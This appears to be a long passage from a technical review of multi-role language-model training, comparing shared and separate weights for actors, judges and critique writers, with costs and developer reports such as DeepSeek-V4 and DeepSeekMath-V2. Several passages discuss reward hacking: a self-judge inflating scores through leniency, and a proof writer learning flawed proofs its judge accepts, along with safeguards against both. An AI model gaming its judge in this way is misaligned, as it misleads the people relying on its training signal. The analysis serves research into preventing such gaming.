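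To test this explanation, the team multiplied each output's loss by the ratio of its role's average length to the overall average. In the 1.7-billion-parameter voting run, the shared adapter then made most of its gain in 136 steps instead of 281, and its peak was within noise of the separate adapters'. The change closed 56% of the gap in the voters' own accuracy early in training and 43% at the peak. The rest of the gap must have another cause. The two jobs may interfere with each other, or the cause may be that they share the optimizer's running averages, which set the size of each update.

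### Why separate adapters later got worse

The reweighted adapter also took on a weakness of the separate ones. Both peaked at step 190 and then declined, while the ordinary shared adapter kept improving slowly. These are the results for the voting workflow on maths at 1.7 billion parameters, over the whole of each run:

| Version | Best accuracy | Reached at step | Change by the end of the run |
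|---|---|---|---|
| One adapter for all roles | 48.6% | 400 | −0.9 |
| One adapter, reweighted by length | 49.2% | 190 | −14.5 |
| An adapter per role | 50.9% | 190 | −10.2 |
| An adapter per role, one update per step | 60.9% | 470 | −2.0 |
| One model trained only to answer | 53.9% | 390 | −0.5 |

The decline seems to come from how often the voters' adapter is updated. In each training step, the system runs 64 problems eight times each and updates an adapter once for every 512 outputs. The aggregator produces 512 outputs, so its adapter gets one update. The three voters together produce 1,536, so their shared adapter gets three. The optimizer moves the weights a roughly similar distance at each update, so three updates, each on a third of the data, move them further than one update on all of it.

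The ordinary shared adapter took four updates per step and moved even further than the voters' adapter, so distance alone does not explain the damage. Successive changes to the voters' adapter were also more alike in direction than chance would produce. As it drifted, the voters' choice of words became far more random and their answers hit the length limit more often. Accuracy fell on the test problems and also on the training problems, where memorisation would have raised it.

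Merging the voters' three updates into one kept the early speed and prevented the decline for at least 500 steps. Accuracy rose to 60.9%, ten points above the first version with separate adapters. Zeng and colleagues describe the decline as delayed because it could still appear in a longer run. Extra updates for parallel roles are not the only possible cause, since the 1.7-billion-parameter evaluator loop has no parallel role and still lost a few points late in training.

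Whether shared or separate adapters do better therefore depends partly on when training stops. If developers save regular checkpoints and keep the best one, separate adapters usually score higher. But at the last step that both runs reached, the shared adapter was ahead by 5.8 points for voting at 1.7 billion parameters and by 9.1 points for the orchestrator at 4 billion. Separate adapters still kept their lead in the evaluator loops on maths.

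Zeng and colleagues did not train a shared adapter with both corrections, the reweighting and fewer updates, so there is no equivalent shared result to compare with the 60.9%. They also ran each combination only once, chose each peak on the same problems they report it for, and trained only adapters, on small models from one family. The separate adapters had more trainable parameters in total, and the runs did not match in tokens or computing time.

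Feng and colleagues also compare shared and separate models using Dr. MAS, their 2026 training method. Zeng and colleagues note that its released code avoids the uneven updates by scaling each model's batches to the number of outputs, so that every model gets the same number of updates, one per step on maths. The separate version uses a full model for each role instead of an adapter. One of the workflows pairs a solver with a verifier on maths problems, which is similar to pairing an actor with a judge.

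### When each role has its own reward

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger-MAS*, trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 8 billion parameters on games, planning, programming and maths. Their programming workflow has a coder and a tester who revise their work in turn. Each agent's reward has two parts:

reward = α × team reward + own reward

with α set to 1. The team reward is the share of trusted tests that the program passes. The coder's own reward depends on its code's pass rate, and the tester's on how many of its tests a known correct program passes. A tester therefore gains nothing from writing tests that correct code would fail.

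The method also changes how GRPO forms its groups. By the second turn, the coder's prompt contains its earlier code and the tester's tests, so two passes through the same problem have different prompts and their rewards can't be compared. Zhao and colleagues instead sample four candidates for each role at each turn, compare those four, and continue with the best.

Zeng and colleagues trained both a single policy on the pooled data of all agents and a separate policy for each agent on that agent's data alone. They conclude that the better choice depends on the task, and they report that it also changed with model size.

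### A searcher and a generator

Park, Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, report a comparison whose result changes during training. Their searcher sends up to four queries to a search engine, and their generator answers the question from the documents found. The generator may abstain if the documents look insufficient.

An outside check decides whether the evidence was sufficient (*s* = 1 or 0) and whether the answer was correct (*a* = 1 or 0). If *v* = 1 means that the generator abstained, the rewards are

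searcher: *s* × (1 − *v*)

generator: *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *v*

The searcher is rewarded only when the evidence it finds is sufficient and the generator uses it. The generator is rewarded for answering correctly when the evidence is sufficient and for abstaining when it is not.

The generator thus acts as a judge of the searcher, but without the leniency problem of ordinary self-judging, because it can withhold the searcher's reward but cannot grant one when the outside check found the evidence insufficient. It could instead become too strict, since abstaining is an easy way to earn a reward. To counter this, Park and colleagues add irrelevant documents to sufficient evidence, so that the generator has to practise answering when the two are mixed. Without these examples, average accuracy fell by 2.6 points.

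To compare shared with separate weights, they trained either one adapter of rank 64 or two of rank 32, which gives both versions the same number of trainable parameters. These are the average scores on seven question-answering tests:

| Base model | One adapter | Two adapters | One fully trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.5% | 39.8% | 42.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.2% | 46.6% | 47.2% |

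With each base model, the two separate adapters did better than the shared one on six of the seven tests. With Qwen3-8B, the shared adapter was slightly ahead early in training, but the separate ones then overtook it and kept extending their lead. Park and colleagues suggest that training on one role helps the other at first, but that the two objectives later interfere with each other.

The difference is small, and the versions used different learning rates. On Qwen3-8B, the team set the learning rate of the searcher's adapter to a fifth of the generator's to keep training stable. A shared adapter has only one rate for both roles. Being able to tune each role separately is an advantage of separate weights, but it is a different advantage from the absence of interference between roles.

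Training all the weights of one shared model (last column) worked better than either version with adapters. With Qwen2.5-7B, the gain from full training was about three times the gain from separating the roles. Park and colleagues did not train two full models, so it remains unknown whether separating the roles would still help with full training.

### A planner and a synthesizer

*IterSynth* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite in a similar task. Its system answers hard questions by searching the web over many rounds. In each round, a planner reads the question and a running summary, then either writes a search query or gives the final answer. A synthesizer reads the search results and rewrites the summary.

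Wu and colleagues took about 10,000 successful examples of the whole process from a much larger model and split them into roughly 87,000 single outputs, half from each role. They fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-8B on all the outputs and, for comparison, two other copies, each on the outputs of a different role. The shared model averaged 44.1% on five tests, and the separate models averaged 40.6% as a pair.

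The shared model scored higher on all five tests, but some tests had few questions. Its largest lead, six points, was on a test with 100 questions.

The separate version used two models of 8 billion parameters each and the shared version used one, although Wu and colleagues describe this as a comparison under the same total parameter budget. In both versions, a model of that size wrote each output. The shared model therefore won with half the total weights, which makes the result more striking.

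They attribute the result to fragmented data, since each separate model trains on only one role's examples. But no role lost any of its own examples. The planner's model still trained on every planner output and missed only the synthesizer's. If the benefit of sharing weights is real transfer, it probably comes from skills that both roles need, such as judging whether a passage is relevant.

The shared model may also have done better because it received more updates. If the comparison used the main model's batch size of 512 and four passes, the shared model would have received about 680 updates and each separate model about 340. Training the separate models for twice as long would show whether the gap comes from the other role's examples or from the extra updates.

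Wu and colleagues used only the shared model in the reinforcement learning that followed, so their comparison covers only supervised fine-tuning. The reinforcement learning results show that roles with shared weights still need separate treatment. Each output received a reward for its final answer plus a score from an outside judge, which used different criteria for the two roles. The average was 50.7% when GRPO compared each output only with others from the same role, and 47.2% when it compared all outputs together. Training on final answers alone gave 48.9%, which was better than comparing all outputs together.

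Suppose, for example, that two planner outputs earn rewards of 0.2 and 0.6, and two synthesizer outputs earn 0.7 and 0.9. GRPO would compare all four with their average, 0.6, so it would give the better planner output no credit and reinforce the worse synthesizer output. Comparing outputs within each role gives the better output of each pair a positive advantage and the worse one a negative advantage. Zeng and colleagues also compare outputs within each role, so this error does not explain why their shared adapters learn slowly.

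### What could reconcile the results

| Study | Roles | Training | Shared and separate versions | Better version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | Generator and evaluator, and two other workflows | Reinforcement learning | One rank-64 adapter, or one per role | Usually separate, at the peak |
| Zhao and colleagues | Coder and tester, among others | Reinforcement learning | One policy, or one per role | Depends on the task |
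| Park and colleagues | Searcher and generator | Reinforcement learning | One rank-64 adapter, or two of rank 32 | Shared early, separate later |
| Wu and colleagues | Planner and synthesizer | Supervised fine-tuning | One full model, or two | Shared |

The number of trainable parameters does not explain the pattern. Separate weights did better than shared weights in Park and colleagues' experiment, where they had no more parameters, and worse in Wu and colleagues' experiment, where they had twice as many.

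The similarity of the roles cannot explain why those two studies disagree either, because both divide a search task in much the same way. Similarity may still matter elsewhere. In the evaluator loop, for example, the generator deliberately leaves answers unfinished, which makes sense only for that role. A single adapter would have to learn this behavior for the generator and suppress it for the evaluator.

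Differences in training length could explain most of the evidence. If roles help each other at first and interfere later, a shared model should do better than separate models after a short fine-tuning stage and worse after hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning. Zeng and colleagues' voting run is consistent with this, since the reweighted shared adapter matched the separate adapters for about 50 steps and then fell slightly behind. The ordinary shared adapter fell behind sooner, probably because the aggregator dominated its gradient.

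Supervised and reinforcement learning also differ in how much data each role gets. Supervised fine-tuning uses a fixed set of examples, so a shared model can benefit from the other role's examples. Reinforcement learning produces new outputs for every role at every step, so a separate model is less likely to run short of training data. A direct test would compare shared and separate versions of one workflow, trained with each method and measured at several points during training.

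How evenly the roles contribute to the gradient probably matters as much as any of these factors. On programming problems, where outputs had similar lengths, Zeng and colleagues found little difference between shared and separate adapters at the same training step, except in the evaluator loop at the two smaller model sizes. A team that finds a shared model slow to learn should therefore check how much each role contributes to the gradient before switching to separate weights.

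### How closely these tasks resemble alignment

The evaluator loop and the solver with a verifier come closest to an actor with a judge. The coder and tester are also fairly close, because the tester writes the standard the coder must meet, much as a model might write a marking guide. Voting, planning and searching divide the work of producing an answer and have no judge in the usual sense.

Even the closest cases differ from alignment training in where the reward comes from. In all four studies, an answer key or a set of tests decided the main reward, so no judge could raise it by becoming more lenient. These comparisons therefore measure how well roles learn together, but not the risk that self-judging inflates scores.

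The finding about short outputs probably carries over. A judge often writes a brief verdict on a long answer, so any method that trains judging and answering in one update, as URPO does, has to balance the two. One-token verdicts are the extreme case, and they seem to have made Lee and colleagues' model worse at answering.

Most alignment pipelines discard the judge after training and release only the actor, and joint training can make the actor worse on its own. The evaluator loop with separate adapters solved 75% of maths problems, but its 4-billion-parameter generator alone got 40% right on its first attempt. The same model got 47% before this training and 67% when trained only to answer.

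## What does it cost to train and coordinate several models?

Giving each role its own weights takes more memory and usually adds computing time and engineering work. Memory is the easiest of these to estimate.

### Memory

Training a model takes about eight times as much memory as storing it. A common setup uses 16 bytes for every parameter in training: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient and 12 for the optimizer. The optimizer keeps a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages based on past gradients, at 4 bytes each. A frozen parameter needs only the 2 bytes for its weight. A model with 7 billion parameters therefore takes about 112 GB to train and 14 GB to store.

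Training an adapter takes much less memory than training the whole model. A rank-64 adapter on all the large matrices of a 7-billion-parameter model has about 160 million parameters, and training them takes about 2.6 GB.

| Arrangement, with 7-billion-parameter models | Calculation | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| One trained model in every role | 112 | 112 GB |
| One trained model, with a frozen copy as judge | 112 + 14 | 126 GB |
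| Actor, judge and refiner, all fully trained | 3 × 112 | 336 GB |
| PPO: trained actor and value model, frozen reward and reference models | 2 × 112 + 2 × 14 | 252 GB |
| GRPO: trained actor, frozen reward and reference models | 112 + 2 × 14 | 140 GB |
| Three adapters on one frozen base | 14 + 3 × 2.6 | 22 GB |

Training a second model accounts for most of the extra memory, since holding a frozen one takes only an eighth as much. Replacing a frozen judge with the actor's own weights saves 14 GB, while dropping PPO's value model, which is trained, saves 112 GB. A single shared model also needs a frozen reference model if training penalises it for moving away from its starting point, which raises the total in the first row to 126 GB. With adapters, the reference needs no extra memory because switching the adapters off restores the original model.

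Real pipelines often combine models of very different sizes. By the same arithmetic, the largest InstructGPT actor, with 175 billion parameters, would need 2,800 GB of memory to train, and its reward model of 6 billion parameters would add 12 GB. Aggarwal and colleagues instead used a judge of 32 billion parameters to train an actor of 1.7 billion. The frozen judge takes 64 GB, more than twice the 27 GB needed to train the actor, and they first had to train the judge, which takes 512 GB.

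The table leaves out several other uses of memory. Training stores activations, the intermediate results of each layer, until it has computed the gradients. Text generation often uses another copy of the weights. It also keeps a cache of results for every earlier token to avoid recomputing them. In a model with the dimensions of Llama 2 7B, the cache takes about half a megabyte per token, or 34 GB for 64 answers of 1,000 tokens. Newer designs have smaller caches, but the cache for long answers can still take more memory than the adapters and their base model combined.

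### Time spent on judging

A generative judge has to write about every answer one token at a time, and sharing weights with the actor does not reduce the number of tokens. Suppose the actor writes eight answers of 1,000 tokens each and the judge writes 500 tokens on each answer. Judging adds 4,000 tokens to the actor's 8,000, or adds 12,000 if the judge votes three times on each answer. A classic reward model avoids most of this computation because it reads each answer once and outputs a number.

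A shared model can avoid processing some text twice. If the judging prompt starts with exactly the actor's prompt and answer, the model can reuse the cache it built while answering. Putting the judge's instructions first prevents this reuse.

Comparing answers takes more judgments than scoring them one by one. For *n* answers, individual scoring takes *n* judgments, while comparing every pair in both orders takes *n*(*n* − 1). Aggarwal and colleagues instead pick one answer at random and compare the others only with that one, in both orders, which takes 2(*n* − 1). With eight answers, the three methods take 8, 56 and 14 judgments. One of their training steps covers 32 prompts, so comparing every pair would take 1,792 judgments, while individual scoring would take 256.

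In *EvoRS*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) timed five ways of judging, all with the same actor, Qwen3-4B, and the same frozen judge, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model. The actor was learning to write texts such as essays and reports, and each main run used eight chips.

| How the judge scored answers | Seconds per training step |
|---|---|
| One fixed list of criteria for the whole task | 511 |
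| Fixed criteria for each prompt | 664 |
| A task list plus criteria drawn from the actor's latest answers | 718 |
| EvoRS, which revises criteria and scoring rules during training | 802 |
| Criteria written for each comparison of two answers | 1,037 |

With the same two models, the slowest judging procedure took twice as long as the fastest. Longer answers may explain some of the difference, but the choice of procedure can greatly affect speed.

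A separate critique writer may add little time if the actor's own work is slow. In *No More Stale Feedback*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models to act in simulated environments, such as a shopping website. Their method, ECHO, which trains a critique writer alongside the actor, took 11% to 25% longer than GRPO without critiques.

On the shopping task, ECHO took 327 seconds and GRPO took 273. ECHO spent 10 seconds on first attempts, 10 on critiques and 272 on revised attempts. GRPO spent 259 seconds on its attempts. Everything else, including model updates, took 35 seconds for ECHO and 14 for GRPO. ECHO's critiques contain at most two brief suggestions, while each attempt can involve many actions. A judge that reasons at length about a chatbot's answer would take a larger share of the time.

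### Placing the models on chips

Developers can put several models on the same chips or give each model its own chips. Models that share chips take turns. The actor answers, the judge scores the answers, and then the actor trains. Every chip can work at every stage, but either all the models must fit in memory at once or the system must move them in and out between stages.

If each model has its own chips, the models don't have to be moved on and off them, but some chips sit idle. Suppose the actor takes 60 seconds to answer, the judge 30 to score and the update 30. The judge's chips are idle for 90 of every 120 seconds. The system can reduce this idle time by sending each answer to the judge as soon as the actor finishes it. It can also start the next batch before the update ends, but those answers come from slightly outdated weights, so training is no longer fully on-policy.

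Each trained model also needs its weights synchronised, because training and text generation usually run in different programs. After an update, the system has to copy the new weights from the training program to the generation program. The copy is 14 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model and about 0.3 GB for a rank-64 adapter. A frozen judge's weights don't change, so they need no copying after the start.

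Even with identical weights, the two programs can compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. Aggarwal and colleagues correct for this by weighting the actor's updates by the ratio of the two probabilities, capped at 2. Each additional trained model has the same problem.

Open-source software now handles much of this work. HybridFlow, a 2024 system whose code is called verl, separates text generation from training and runs both across many chips. It mainly serves pipelines that train one actor. *UnityMAS-O* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends it to several trained roles.

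In UnityMAS-O, developers list the roles and assign each one to a model. Several or all roles can share a model. Each model has a group of processes that generates its text, stores its training data and updates its weights. A central controller sends each request to the right group, collects the text and assigns the rewards. Bulky data, such as the probability of every generated token, stay with the group that produced them. The controller runs many problems at once, so different models can work on different problems at the same time.

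Chen, Zhang and colleagues used the system to compare one shared model with separate models on a search task with five roles. One version used a single 3-billion-parameter model for every role. The other used four models of that size, with the planner and the answer writer sharing one. The score, from 0 to 1, measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct answer. Both versions started at about 0.20. The shared model peaked at 0.522 after 1,400 steps and the separate models at 0.529 after 1,350.

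*UnityMAS-O* does not report memory use or speed for the two versions, but the arithmetic above can be used to estimate memory roughly. The system trains with PPO, so each model also has a value model. If the value model is the same size, the shared version needs 96 GB and the separate one 384 GB. In this one comparison, the separate version used four times the memory to learn slightly faster, and its final score was almost the same.

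### A judge prepared for its actor

Training changes the actor's answers, so a fixed judge eventually has to score answers unlike those it was trained on. One way to address this is to train the judge on answers from the actor it will score, then freeze the judge.

Aggarwal and colleagues trained a judge for an actor based on Qwen3-1.7B. The untrained actor wrote 16 answers to each of a set of hard maths problems, and GPT-OSS-120B labelled every answer right or wrong. From these they made a balanced set of 18,774 examples. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-32B as a judge that reasons before it gives a score, with a reward of 1 when the score matched the label. The judge then supplied the reward for training the actor on 3,000 problems, without seeing reference answers.

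They repeated the actor's training with other judges. The maths column is an average over five competition tests:

| Judge | Maths | Physics |
|---|---|---|
| None, actor before training | 35.2 | 15.6 |
| AceMath-7B, a single-number reward model | 36.1 | 16.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, the actor's own starting model | 38.8 | 17.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 41.3 | 16.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, not trained as a judge | 41.9 | 16.5 |
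| Qwen3-32B, trained on the actor's answers | 43.4 | 18.8 |

The actor gained 3.6 points in maths with its own starting model as judge. Using the untrained 32-billion-parameter judge instead added another 3.1 points, and training that judge added 1.5 more. The team used 128 H200 chips, which are high-end Nvidia processors, to train the judge and 64 to train the actor. These counts don't give the total compute, which also depends on how long each job ran. The training problems included no physics, and in that subject the trained judge was the only large one that worked better than the small one.

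The trained judge also worked better than GPT-OSS-120B, the model that had labelled its training examples. Training on this actor's typical mistakes may have helped. GPT-OSS-120B may also have had reference answers when labelling, which would have made labelling easier than judging.

Aggarwal and colleagues report that judges trained on a different model's answers gave a less useful signal. But their own judge was trained only on the actor's first answers and then stayed fixed for up to 1,000 training steps. It matched the actor well at the start but probably less well by the end.

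### Judges and critique writers that keep training

A judge can instead continue to train with the actor. This keeps it up to date with the actor's answers, but an update may adapt the actor to verdicts that the judge will soon change. As with a live self-judge, the reward can also rise because the judge has become more lenient, especially if nothing outside the two models corrects the judge.

*Cooper* (2025) and *RL Tango* (2025) train their models on different schedules. *Cooper* updates the actor and a reward model within the same training step. The reward model receives the question, the actor's answer and a reference answer, so its scores stay tied to something neither model can change. *RL Tango* trains the actor for a set number of steps, then the judge for a set number, and repeats the cycle. The judge writes an assessment of each step of a solution. Alternating gives each model a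 steady target during its turn, but the judge becomes slightly outdated while the actor trains.

ECHO updates an actor and a critique writer together. The two start from the same base model and have separate weights. For each task:

1. The actor makes a first attempt, and an outside scorer gives it a score *s*₀ between 0 and 1.
2. The critique writer sees the attempt and the score, and writes eight critiques.
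3. The actor tries again once with each critique, and the scorer gives each new attempt a score *s*₁.
4. GRPO trains the actor on the eight new attempts and the critique writer on its eight critiques.

A critique earns

ln( (1.1 − *s*₀) ÷ (1.1 − *s*₁) )

which is positive if the new attempt scores higher and negative if it scores lower. The formula gives more credit for improvements near the top of the scale, where they are harder to make. Raising a score from 0.10 to 0.15 earns about 0.05, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 earns 0.29.

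Li, Jiang and colleagues also ran ECHO with the critique writer frozen. These are the results for actors with 4 billion parameters:

| Task | GRPO without critiques | ECHO | ECHO, frozen critique writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 82.4 | 90.0 | 83.6 |
| Household tasks | 87.5 | 91.3 | 85.8 |
| Science experiments | 79.1 | 82.9 | 68.6 |
| Searching for answers | 33.3 | 47.3 | 40.3 |

Freezing the critique writer lowered the score on every task. On household tasks and science experiments, the actor would have done better without critiques. With a 7-billion-parameter model, this was true only for the science experiments.

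The team's explanation is that the critiques became outdated. Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the critiques from the normal runs by how specific they were. On the shopping task, the share of general advice fell from 62% early in training to 9% late, while the share of critiques that identified a precise error rose from 13% to 42%. The actor first had to learn to use the website, and later made subtler mistakes. The frozen critique writer also did well on this task at first but fell behind later.

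But the frozen critique writer had apparently never trained for these tasks, so its critiques may have been poor from the start as well as increasingly out of date. The size of the drop therefore doesn't measure how quickly a good critique writer becomes outdated. Freezing a critique writer halfway through a normal run, and continuing to train only the actor, would separate the two problems.

### Changing the criteria instead of the weights

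Changing a judge's instructions can also adapt it without training. EvoRS keeps the judge's weights fixed and revises its criteria, how it scores each one and how the scores combine. Every five training steps, an agent based on GPT-5.4 examines recent answers and their scores. If it finds a problem, it proposes several revisions. The system tests them and the current version on the same recent answers, and adopts a revision only if it fixes the problem without making the scores less useful elsewhere.

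In one writing run, the agent found at step 25 that the answers had begun to look like filled-in templates and that the judge hardly distinguished between them. The agent proposed tightening three of the six criteria, for instance by penalising placeholder text, invented detail and visible word counts.

Li, Chen and colleagues also show how a fixed checklist can stop being informative. They scored answers from before training and from step 120 of a run that used fixed criteria. The average checklist score rose from 0.88 to 0.95, and the share of prompts on which all answers tied, from which GRPO learns nothing, rose from 19% to 53%. When they scored the same answers on a continuous scale, ties fell from 50% to 34%, so the problem depends on the scoring method as well as on how long the criteria have been in use.

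Three other models rated the trained actors on writing and on role-play:

| Judging criteria during training | Writing | Role-play |
|---|---|---|
| None, actor before training | 54.9 | 60.9 |
| One fixed list | 56.3 | 59.9 |
| EvoRS, but only the criteria may change | 56.6 | 61.2 |
| EvoRS's final version, used from the start | 56.3 | 60.6 |
| EvoRS | 57.0 | 65.7 |

The fourth row is the most informative. Using GPT-5.4's finished design from the start gave almost none of the benefit on role-play, so GPT-5.4's advice alone doesn't seem to explain the gain, even though it is probably a stronger model than the judge. Criteria that suit a trained actor may not suit one that has just started training, which would explain why the order of the revisions mattered. The differences on writing are under a point and could be due to chance.

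*When the Critic Falls Behind* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a system that trains no weights. The method improves an agent by rewriting the software around its model, such as its prompts, tools and memory. A list of criteria guides these changes, and the system revises that list too. On new tasks, the agent averaged 53.7% with the evolving list, 45.8% with no list and 44.4% with the original list kept throughout.

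The average covers five subject areas, however, and the fixed list was better than no list in three of them. It was much worse in the other two, programming and office work. Outdated criteria can evidently do harm, but not in every area. The result is also only an analogy for training a judge, since the model's weights never changed.

Most of these designs let the judge or its criteria change but keep some outside check. Cooper uses reference answers, and ECHO uses an outside scorer. Chen, Yan and colleagues accept a change only if it raises the score on a separate set of tasks. EvoRS has the weakest check, because it tests revisions on the actor's own answers without an answer key.

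### Data, versions and blame

Each trained role needs its own data. Aggarwal and colleagues needed labelled answers to train the judge but only unlabelled problems to train the actor. They also trained the judge with verl and the actor with fairseq2, so they had two sets of training code to maintain.

Every role also has settings to tune. Li, Jiang and colleagues avoided a second search by using the same learning rate for the actor and the critique writer, but sharing a rate doesn't always work. Park and colleagues needed a lower rate for one of their two adapters to keep training stable. Zeng and colleagues found that uneven numbers of optimizer steps could make a role worse.

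Kim, Khalifa and colleagues found that a critique writer that has adapted to one actor may help another less, so developers need to record which versions of the two models were trained together. If they save both models every 50 steps over 1,000 steps, they have 20 versions of each and 400 possible pairs. Testing only the pairs saved at the same step reduces the number of tests to 20, but it can miss a better combination.

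It can be hard to tell which role caused a wrong final answer. The actor may have made an error that no refiner could repair, the judge may have approved a bad draft, or the refiner may have ignored a good critique. UnityMAS-O's programming workflow uses rewards that partly address this problem. A planner and a coder write a program, a reflector comments on the test results, and the planner and coder try again. For the first attempt, the planner and coder each receive a reward equal to the share of tests that their program passes. For each later attempt, the reflector, planner and coder all receive the change in that share from the previous attempt.

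Suppose the three programs pass 40%, 70% and 60% of the tests. The first planner and coder each receive a reward of 0.4. The reflector that comments on their program, and the planner and coder that respond, receive 0.3 each. In the last round, all three roles receive −0.1. The rewards show that the last round made the program worse, but not whether the comments were bad or the coder misused them. To find out, a developer could give the same coder different comments, or give the same comments to a different coder.

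Developers can also test each role separately when the roles share weights. UnityMAS-O does this by labeling every output with its role, even when one model writes them all. Fixing a single role is harder, because any update meant to fix the judge also changes the actor.

### Replacing or checking one part

With separate weights, developers can replace a judge without changing anything else. Li, Chen and colleagues compared two judges for training an 8-billion-parameter role-play actor. The actor scored 64.5 before training, 66.4 after training with a 27-billion-parameter judge, and 65.7 with an 8-billion-parameter one. Training with the smaller judge gave much of the same gain, and its weights take up about 16 GB of memory instead of 54 GB.

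Replacing the judge can also show whether it is the cause of a failure. In another experiment, Aggarwal and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on problems whose answers are objects such as matrices and equations. They changed only the judge, which had the correct answer and had to decide whether the actor's answer was equivalent. They had also tested each judge on 168 difficult cases that people had labelled:

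| Judge | Agreement with people | Actor's average score after training |
|---|---|---|
| None, actor before training | – | 13.3 |
| math-verify, a program that applies fixed rules | 6% | 16.3 |
| general-verifier, a model of 1.5 billion parameters | 83% | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95% | 31.8 |

The problems and the actor's starting point were held constant, so the low score in the third row must come from the judge or from chance. Chance is unlikely because the gap to the last row is so large.

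A separate frozen judge is also easier to audit. Apart from random variation, it scores a given response the same way before and after the actor trains, so earlier tests of the judge itself remain valid. A judge that shares live weights with the actor may behave differently after the next update, so developers would have to retest it.

A judge that does well on a fixed test does not always provide a good reward, though. Training with the model that agreed with people on 83% of the cases produced a worse actor than training with math-verify, which agreed on 6%. The 168 test cases were ones on which math-verify and OpenAI's o3 had disagreed, so they exaggerate how often math-verify is wrong. Auditing a separate judge, like auditing a live self-judge, requires fresh answers from the actor during training.

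## Which arrangements do large developers report using?

Some developers of very large models now report that the actor judges its own answers during training. Others use a separate judge, and some use both for different tasks. Developers usually describe the arrangement in a few paragraphs and test only the finished model, so their reports are better evidence of what they do than of which arrangement works best.

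The older reports describe separate judges. OpenAI's InstructGPT and Anthropic's Constitutional AI both trained the actor against a reward model with its own weights. Both reports date from 2022, so they may not reflect what either company does now.

### DeepSeek-V4 as its own judge

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. For tasks that fixed rules or test cases cannot check, DeepSeek writes marking guides for the prompts and has a generative reward model (GRM) score the answers. It no longer trains a reward model on human labels to output a single number for these tasks.

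That judge is the actor itself. According to the report, "the actor network natively functions as the GRM", and reinforcement learning trains its judging and answering together. The published URPO study tests a similar design on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

*DeepSeek-V4* gives two reasons for using one model as both actor and judge. The judge can use all of the actor's reasoning ability, which should make its scores more robust. It also needs only a small, varied set of human annotations, because the model can apply its reasoning to tasks that the annotations do not cover.

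Both reasons are plausible, but the report does not test them. It claims "superior performance" without naming the alternative, and none of its evaluations compares the self-judge with a separate judge or a frozen copy. It also does not state the number of annotations or the reward for a good verdict, or describe any safeguard against the judge becoming more lenient. The human annotations presumably give the judge an outside standard, as the preference data do in URPO.

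The finished model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, does well on the kinds of tasks a self-judge would have scored. On everyday Chinese writing tasks, it won 62.7% of comparisons with Gemini 3.1 Pro and lost 34.1%. Blinded human graders compared it with Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 office tasks and rated it at least as good 63% of the time. On the hardest writing prompts, it won 45.9% of comparisons with Claude Opus 4.5 and lost 52.0%. These results make a severe collapse of the self-judge unlikely, but a separate judge might have done as well or better.

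### DeepSeekMath-V2: separate in training, then merged

DeepSeek described the judge from an earlier project much more fully. Shao and colleagues built DeepSeekMath-V2 to write mathematical proofs, and kept the judge and the proof writer separate while either was being trained.

The team began with 17,503 competition problems that ask for a proof. An existing DeepSeek model wrote and revised proofs, and mathematicians scored a sample of them to train the first judge. Mathematicians also scored that judge's analyses, and the team used those scores to train a second judge, which checks whether the faults the first one lists are real. The team then trained the first judge on both tasks, so that one model could assess proofs and check other assessments.

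The proof writer needed more than a good outside judge. When the team asked it to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even where the judge easily found flaws. The team therefore made the self-assessment part of the reward:

reward = 0.76 × *s* + 0.24 × (1 − |*s′* − *s*|) × *m*

Here *s* is the judge's score for the proof, *s′* is the score the writer gives itself, and *m* is the judge's mark for the quality of the self-assessment. The factor 1 − |*s′* − *s*| is the same reward for closeness that trained the judge. A response in the wrong format earns nothing. The table gives the highest possible reward in each case, with *m* equal to 1:

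| Judge's score for the proof | Writer gives itself 0 | Writer gives itself 0.5 | Writer gives itself 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

In every row, the writer's reward is highest when its own score matches the judge's. A worthless proof earns nothing if the writer rates it perfect, and up to 0.24 if the writer rates it a failure. A perfect proof earns at least 0.76, so the writer cannot do better by producing bad proofs and rating them accurately. The writer's own score never counts as a reward by itself, which removes the direct incentive to inflate it. The writer could still learn to produce flawed proofs that the judge accepts.

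To limit that problem, the team kept retraining the judge on the writer's new proofs. Labelling them by hand became slower as the errors became subtler, so the team automated it:

1. The judge analyses each new proof several times.
2. When an analysis reports a fault, the judge checks several times whether the fault is real, and the majority decides.
3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score survive this check, the proof gets that score.
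4. If no reported fault survives, the proof gets a 1. The team discards any other proof or sends it to a mathematician.

This works because confirming a fault that someone has pointed out is easier than finding it. Repeating the analysis also helps. If each analysis has a 20% chance of finding a flaw, and the analyses are independent, all 16 will miss it less than 3% of the time. However, analyses from one model are not fully independent. If the judge never detects a flaw, the proof would still score 1, and the next judge would be trained on that label. Automatic labels entirely replaced human ones in the last two rounds, and Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with experts' judgments in quality checks.

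In each round, the team trains the judge first, then copies its weights and trains the copy to write proofs. It then combines both skills in one model by rejection fine-tuning, which means sampling many outputs and training on only the good ones. The next round's judge starts from this combined model. The final proof writer can therefore also judge proofs, although a judge with separate weights supplied its rewards.

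Mathematicians graded the final model's competition proofs. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. These results required a compute-intensive search in which the model writes, checks and revises many proofs. Each round pairs each of the 64 best proofs with eight analyses, and the search stops after 16 rounds or once a proof passes all 64 checks.

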